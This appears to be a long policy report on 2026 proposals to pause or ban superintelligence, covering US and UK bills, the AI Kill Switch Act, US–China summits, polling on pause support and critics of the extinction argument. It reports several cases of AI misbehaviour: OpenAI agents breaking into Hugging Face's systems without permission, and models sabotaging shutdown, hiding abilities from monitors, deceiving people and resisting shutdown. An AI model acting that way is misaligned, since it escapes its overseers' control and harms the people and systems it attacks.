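No government has signed a treaty that pauses or caps AI development. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had promised to limit AI development, though a few legislators had proposed laws that would limit it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but they talked about particular dangers rather than how powerful AI should become.

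### Sanders and Casar's ban

In March Bernie Sanders, the independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the building of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

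The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

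This pause would be easier to end than PauseAI's, because officials would only have to finish their rules, while PauseAI's depends on someone solving alignment. The ban has no exit condition, which would make it harder to end than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Congress would have to repeal it even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe.

Sanders presents the bill as a way of holding companies to their word. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and he says none has done much to follow through (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). When Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower progress in September, he replied that this was a start but not enough, and that people racing towards a cliff should hit the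 brakes (Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*).

Some employees of AI companies support him. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors without endorsing their ban and asked for something "more measured".

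The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the next Congress begins. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, and complained that a restaurant that made its customers sick would face stricter treatment than companies whose product might kill everyone (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)).

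### Would it outlaw today's AI?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best current models already meet that definition. The press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

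The narrower definition doesn't settle the matter, because the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. They include the ability to

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it,
- get around restrictions to hack into computers,
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,
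- deceive humans, and
- modify its own functions.

Bernie Sanders's superintelligence bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the capabilities it lists, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. If that description is accurate, the leading companies already own systems that the bill would outlaw.

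Reason, a libertarian magazine, dislikes most regulation, but it seems right on this point. The deception trait alone might cover most chatbots. Some of this reach is deliberate, since Casar says the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous abilities. He also says it would not pause all AI, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model after retraining it, though no company has yet managed to stop its models from lying.

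Sanders and Casar would restrict what AI systems are able to do, so a company might find out only after training that it possessed an illegal system. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by capping compute and letting people keep the models they have. Sanders and Casar's criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, Reason notes, so a company could not safely train a model and hope it turned out to be legal. People who see these abilities as the last warning before superintelligence may think the law should be this strict.

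In November, Casar called for starting with a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A new bill would have to define where ordinary AI help with writing code ends and self-improvement begins. Amodei is trying to draw the same line with his waiting period.

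### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Sobel's bill, introduced in September, would ban "a system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, a supporter of the bill called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged Britain to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

That is a shrewd appeal to MPs who care more about sovereignty than extinction. It is less convincing as a plan for keeping Britain safe, because a superintelligence built in California could disempower the British state as easily as one built in London. The ban would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but the company could move the work abroad. The bill might still set an example for other countries, and ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

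This definition, like the one in MIRI's draft, describes an ability that no inspector could safely test. More immediately, the government has declined to support the bill, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government help.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical means to restrict their models or shut them down, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. It would not stop anyone from building more powerful AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

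According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could issue an order if an AI sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities from monitors, or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage would also justify an order. The response would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to disable a single ability. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could then inspect the result. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

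Like the conditional treaty, the bill sets out in advance what should happen if AI misbehaves. But Barten wants development to stop before anyone loses control, and most of the bill's triggers describe a loss of control that has already begun. The bill would be useful after an accident that people survive. ControlAI, which wants a ban, still supports the bill (Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*).

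In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to end a cyberattack immediately. The Hugging Face incident supports his view, because an attack can't be shut off before someone notices it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done, according to Sanders's office. Thierer also fears that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That is possible, but the bill would not prevent a careful company from doing more.

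It may matter more that the bill does not clearly cover models that a company is still testing internally, since at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. The bill applies to systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

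### What Trump and Beijing say about slowing down

Even if Congress passed one of these bills, Trump would probably oppose a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, the president said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He blamed "very negative forces" for growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's article *Pacing The Frontier*. At the United Nations on 22 September, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

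The president also announced that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House has used the word for AI in general ever since. This is confusing because campaigners use it for a technology that does not exist yet and that they want to ban, while the president uses it for an industry he is proud of. When American officials promise to discuss superintelligence, they may therefore mean existing AI, such as chatbots.

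Trump accepts some oversight of AI. In June he created a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release, and he has since announced plans for an AI czar (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Neither measure restricts what companies may build.

China's government was just as dismissive of the essay. It described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and had asked for tighter chip controls, so Beijing had an obvious reason to see a slowdown as a way to keep China behind. Its reply does not show what it would do if Washington offered equal limits on both countries.

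The distrust began before the essay. Asia Times (2026) reported that when Washington showed interest in talks over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans were afraid of losing the race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Each side suspects the other of using safety as a tactic, so a proposal from either will be hard to sell to the other.

### The September summit

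Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI between their governments. These would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would deliver.

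Before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Sanders asked the two presidents for a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for basic inspections and safety standards.

They got neither. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

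The channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power grid. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent a war. Reports of such incidents might also help both countries agree on which events should trigger a pause. But the governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong, and the company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

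### Shenzhen, and then Miami

Before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, protesters in San Francisco and Paris called on them to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the presidents instead agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". Under the second wording, a drone might be allowed to choose its own target as long as a person had approved the operation. Even so, the agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

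The agreement would reduce the danger that a machine might start or escalate a war. It restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to train any system they like. It also wouldn't do much about the danger that worries MIRI, because a superintelligence that had escaped human control would act without a military commander's approval.

On the same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific countries that AI was "almost completely good" apart from some "bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). If he means this, better verification may not change his mind, because he might want to race even if inspectors could prove that China had stopped.

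American policy that week was consistent with racing for the lead in AI. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains for AI. The next day the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Allies who control the supply of chips are for now using that power to stay ahead, though they could one day use it to enforce a treaty, as MIRI proposes.

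Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the business they have left for that meeting concerns tariffs.

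## Does the public support a pause, and do extinction warnings persuade?

Trump's opposition to a slowdown puts him at odds with most Americans. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of his handling of it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But many people who think AI is moving too fast don't want it to stop. In American polls since late 2025, support for a pause ranges from 30% to 68%, depending largely on which other answers the pollster offers.

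### Two questions, both with 64%

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just before the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports the same figure, 64%, for two different questions.

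One question was about how developers should proceed with "superhuman AI". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. That is close to the prohibition in the institute's statement. In the other question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, which is closer to what PauseAI wants.

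The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could support several approaches at once. Since 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development, at least 37% of the sample must have backed both, although companies can't pause and develop slowly at the same time. In the full results, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among people who scored worst on a quiz about what AI can do, yet 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable.

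Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters told respondents that it might arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. This description is fairly balanced, but many people were probably forming an opinion as they answered. Some also seem to have misread the questions. When the pollsters asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad one.

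Of the people who scored high on the quiz, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This counts against the idea that the public is afraid only because it doesn't understand AI. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measures whether someone has heard the reasons for worry.

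Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstates the poll when he says in the press release by Hardin that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. But about 16% were content with either that or development through normal business processes, so his 95% includes roughly one American in nine who would let companies carry on much as they do now.

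### What lies behind PauseAI's range

In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI says the American public "strongly supports a pause" and puts support at 64% to 69%, but it doesn't give the questions, sample sizes or dates. The proposal is a year older than the institute's poll, so its 64% must come from another source.

Campaigners already had many polls to choose from. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), last updated in January 2024, lists 45 high-quality surveys with widely varying questions. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023, partly to check an earlier YouGov poll about a pause. Its researchers Elsey and Moss later summarised the result as support for regulation and "even a pause on some types of AI development". Such a pause is much narrower than the one PauseAI demands. A few months after the Rethink Priorities poll,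 YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Of these, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

These polls suggest that caution was popular long before the incidents of 2026. They give little evidence of how many people would choose a complete stop over a slower pace, because they didn't include a direct choice between the two.

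### When slowing down is an option

Several pollsters asked about a pause in September 2026, when warnings from inside AI companies were widely reported. The progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had just announced. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence, including 63% of Republicans.

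Public First, a London research firm, asked a more demanding question for Politico. Between 13 and 15 September, it asked 2,064 US adults whether developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI is already good enough, or continue because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause was lower, at 48%, and 22% didn't know, as TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four choices for what American AI companies should do, from stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems to speeding up. Only 30% of respondents chose stopping, while 47% chose slowing down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the results for the other two choices.

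| Poll of Americans | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" until AI is proved safe | 64% support |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
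| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, keep the same pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |

The polls differ in other ways, including who took part, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern is what one would expect if many people choose a pause because the poll offers no other way to express caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

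Pacing, which many company insiders favour, seems to be the most popular single policy. PauseAI can fairly say that 77% of Americans want companies to stop or slow down, but it can't count all of them as supporters of a pause. Only a small share want companies to go faster, which is little encouragement for Trump.

### Opinion abroad

Public First also asked its question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, surveying more than 2,000 people in each country. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In most of the six countries, supporters were the largest group but no more than about half, so Digi24 overstates the result when it describes a majority in favour of a pause.

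The pollsters also asked whether AI would destroy humanity. In the United States, 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that an average of 12% across the six countries chose the most pessimistic answer. It is hard to know how literally to take this, because someone almost certain that AI would destroy humanity should presumably want at least a pause, and probably take further action.

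All six countries are Western and fairly rich, so they are a poor guide to whether people elsewhere would support a global treaty. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can like a technology and still want limits on it, but campaigners shouldn't assume that people everywhere feel the same way about AI as people in San Francisco or London.

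### Did the summer change people's minds?

Americans' expectations of harm from AI changed little after the attack on Hugging Face in July and the insiders' warnings in September. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked the same question in late September, the figure was 53%.

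The September poll had 1,202 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points (최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*). If the March poll had a similar margin, a difference of less than about 5 points between the two could be chance. So opinion on this question became more negative in the year before the incidents and then stayed roughly where it was. Opposition to building data centres nearby rose by more than 5 points, from 65% to 72%, but worries about electricity prices and jobs could explain the rise as easily as worries about rogue AI.

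The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has not clearly risen either. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026). The Associated Press and NORC found 64% in the autumn. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and Pew let people answer "not sure". Without the 16% who did, its figure would be 75%. The share can therefore appear to rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which two polls are compared.

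Other evidence points to growing worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported the trend in the US, based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar one that month. This evidence and the earlier findings could both be true if people who already disliked AI became more worried, or if they became more worried about disasters than about their own daily lives.

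A steady average may also hide a growing split between the parties. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the autumn, the Associated Press and NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The comparison is rough because the polls came from different pollsters. Still, Trump had spent September arguing against a slowdown, and voters often follow their party's leader on subjects they haven't thought much about. If that is happening with AI, campaigners may soon find it harder to win the Republican votes that a ban would need.

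### China and the price of a pause

Most Americans favor caution on AI even when reminded of competition with China, which politicians who oppose a slowdown usually cite. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority supported stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

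People can easily agree with words like "careful" and "stricter", though, without committing to a stop. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% also said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, about twice the share who said it mattered little or not at all. In the same CBS News poll in which they asked for a slowdown, most Americans said they want their country to develop AI faster than China does. Almost half of Trump's voters told Public First that the country must not fall behind even if keeping up means taking risks.

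Wanting to slow AI development and stay ahead of China is inconsistent only if China doesn't slow down too. A treaty that slowed both countries would satisfy both wishes, so its supporters have a better argument than those who want a pause by American companies alone. Quinnipiac asked only about American companies, so the 30% support it found may understate support for an agreement that also bound China.

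None of these questions included possible downsides of a pause, such as later medicines, lower wages or smaller pensions. In the survey by the Associated Press and NORC, most people rated economic growth, human control and protecting jobs as highly important aims of AI policy. Respondents could select all of these aims, but a government that paused AI would have to choose between some of them. A Quinnipiac question came closer to including a downside, and 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see a slowdown as a downside.

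People may also support a pause without caring much about it. Elsey and Moss estimated in 2023 that most US adults did not actively worry about the negative effects of AI, even though they would favour pausing some of it. Worry has probably spread since then. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. But concern expressed when a pollster raises the subject doesn't show how many people would change their vote over it, which a politician will want to know.

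### Testing the effect of headlines

Polls show how many people are worried about AI, but not whether warnings caused the worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of warnings in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the headlines consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the New York Times.

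Participants then rated existential and immediate harms from AI. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
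| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they corrected for it. Only the rises of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were still clearly significant. The headlines therefore persuade people, but only a little. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest don't move.

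Participants also continued to rate existential harm as less likely than immediate harm. Quinnipiac's respondents had similar priorities two years later, when 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press but worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job.

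Campaigners might win over as many people by warning about concentrated power as by warning about extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about concentrating power in the hands of whoever creates it, a difference well within the margin of error. But people are often poor judges of what would change their minds, so an experiment that showed each argument to a different group would be better evidence than these ratings.

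The Zurich experiments have limits too. They measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show whether the effect lasts a week or builds up over years of news. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Hoes and Gilardi asked some of them about petitions and AI policy, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk, and people can become more afraid of AI without coming to support a pause. The experiments also predate the Hugging Face attack, and a report of a real event may be more persuasive than a prediction.

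### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In the first study, people who read the extinction headlines became slightly more concerned about immediate harms rather than less, perhaps because a warning about one danger makes a technology look worse in general.

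The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study found a small rise. The reported figures for that rise imply a 95% range from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42 but compatible with a small one. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the complaint as simply false, though the studies suggest that any distraction among readers is small and inconsistent.

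Institutions may behave differently from readers. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a regulator with ten investigators has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that the Zurich results are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Answering it would take evidence from budgets and laws, such as whether spending on present harms fell where governments began to take extinction seriously.

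## Do journalists and critics find the extinction argument credible?

Critics have complained since the first days of the pause letter that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper warning that fluent machine-written text fools people into seeing a mind behind it. The researchers who wrote the paper promptly disowned the letter.

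### The critics of 2023

Their reply, published by the research institute DAIR (2023) on 31 March, called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. DAIR's researchers wanted people to look at how AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

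PauseAI would agree with most of DAIR's criticism of the industry. DAIR described the race to build larger systems as a series of profit-driven choices that regulators could change, and it wanted companies to answer for what their products do.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against presenting science fiction as science. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

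Nature's two points concern the effects of extinction talk, not whether AI could kill everyone. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editorial dismissed that question without engaging with it, although the blog is sceptical of the danger. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that Nature had not considered the consequences of being wrong. Needless worry would waste some attention and money, but wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to total loss. That is a good reason to examine the extinction argument, but it can't show that the argument is sound, because the same reasoning would apply to any imagined catastrophe.

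In August, Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* answered the distraction charge by arguing that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Later experiments in Zurich found little sign that extinction headlines distract readers. Nature's prediction about regulation has also held up poorly. When extinction warnings reached a mass audience in September 2026, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk and other politicians called for federal rules, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Nature's worry about competition between countries looks better founded, given how Trump talks about China.

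*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned the sincerity of the people who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. It asked whether they thought existing systems, or their immediate successors, might wipe everyone out. If so, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything to governments. But a signatory could consistently have feared the systems of 2030 and not those of 2023. The question is harder to answer for anyone still building AI who expects dangerous systems within a year or two.

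### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who had said the pause letter added to the hype, later set out a rival account of AI's future with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work, especially in work where mistakes can be fatal.

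Narayanan and Kapoor care less about how intelligent a system is than about how much power people give it. They think a system that misread its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would therefore put more effort into making society resilient to accidents and misuse than into restricting who can build powerful models.

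The argument that AI will be adopted slowly, as it earns trust, works well against scenarios in which people give a new machine control of everything, but less well against those in which the machine takes control without permission. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anyone's permission, and without first earning trust in a less important job. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also wouldn't help much if the danger began inside an AI company, where the newest models are used before anyone else has them.

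### Where readers leave Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book sets out the extinction argument in full, and critics have disputed different steps of it. Jacob Aron, who reviewed the book for New Scientist, found the argument superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* rejects the extinction argument's premise about goals. It complains that believers used to predict that AI would develop malign intentions, and now insist that it makes no difference whether AI has intentions at all. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win, and dismiss the question as a matter of definition. The Hinternet replies that the answer affects what a machine will do next, and that much of their book makes sense only if machines become conscious.

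The chess example supports Yudkowsky and Soares up to a point. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will protect its queen without deciding whether the program is conscious. But Stockfish never tries to stop its owner from closing it, because it has no aims beyond the board. The book's argument depends on a machine that pursues an aim across very different situations, including ones its makers never foresaw. Whether a machine would do this is a question about behaviour, which researchers can study without settling what consciousness is.

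Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, disputes an earlier step in the argument. It calls artificial general intelligence scientifically meaningless because the term covers only skills that companies can measure and sell, and leaves out others such as empathy. It attributes AI's real successes to models that do one thing very well, such as the one that predicts the shapes of proteins.

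Neither point weakens the extinction argument much. A machine without empathy could still design a virus or break into a power grid, and its lack of empathy is no reason to worry less. The claim about narrow models was out of date when Prospect published it. By then, general-purpose models had become strong programmers, and one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids.

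Jesse Singal, a journalist with no stake in the dispute, neither fully accepts nor dismisses the extinction argument. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, he tells readers that advances in AI might kill them all, then calls this a very controversial claim that some smart people take seriously and others consider hysterical nonsense. He also explains that the argument doesn't require a machine to be malicious, a point many critics miss.

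### Pinker against Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has expressed doubts about AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that believers begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, and put his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

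Pinker and believers in the extinction argument disagree first about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. In his view, believers treat intelligence as an amount of power, placing animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on a single scale that they extend to a machine that knows everything.

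Alexander says his argument needs only the obvious fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He reasons that if the same process produces GPT-7, 8 and 9, some later model will surpass humans. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming, so models that improve at one task tend to improve at the others. Alexander accepts that today's models are uneven, but expects even their weak points to pass the human level eventually. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017 which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because size has so many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

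Pinker's past predictions make this part of the dispute easier to judge. In 2022 he and Alexander argued over whether larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 he pointed out that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. He now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, the Chinese technology site ITHome reports.

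Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether models keep getting more capable across the board, but his answer to Pinker's point about experiments is weaker. A strong correlation between test scores doesn't show that a machine could work out, just by thinking, how to build a weapon that kills everyone. A hostile AI would probably have to test things in the real world, which would slow it down and might leave traces that give people a chance to catch it. However, AI agents can already act on the internet, so they don't have to rely on thought alone.

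Pinker also argues that people who predict doom confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He mainly criticises the idea of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. He finds it preposterous that a system clever enough to do this would pursue one goal so madly.

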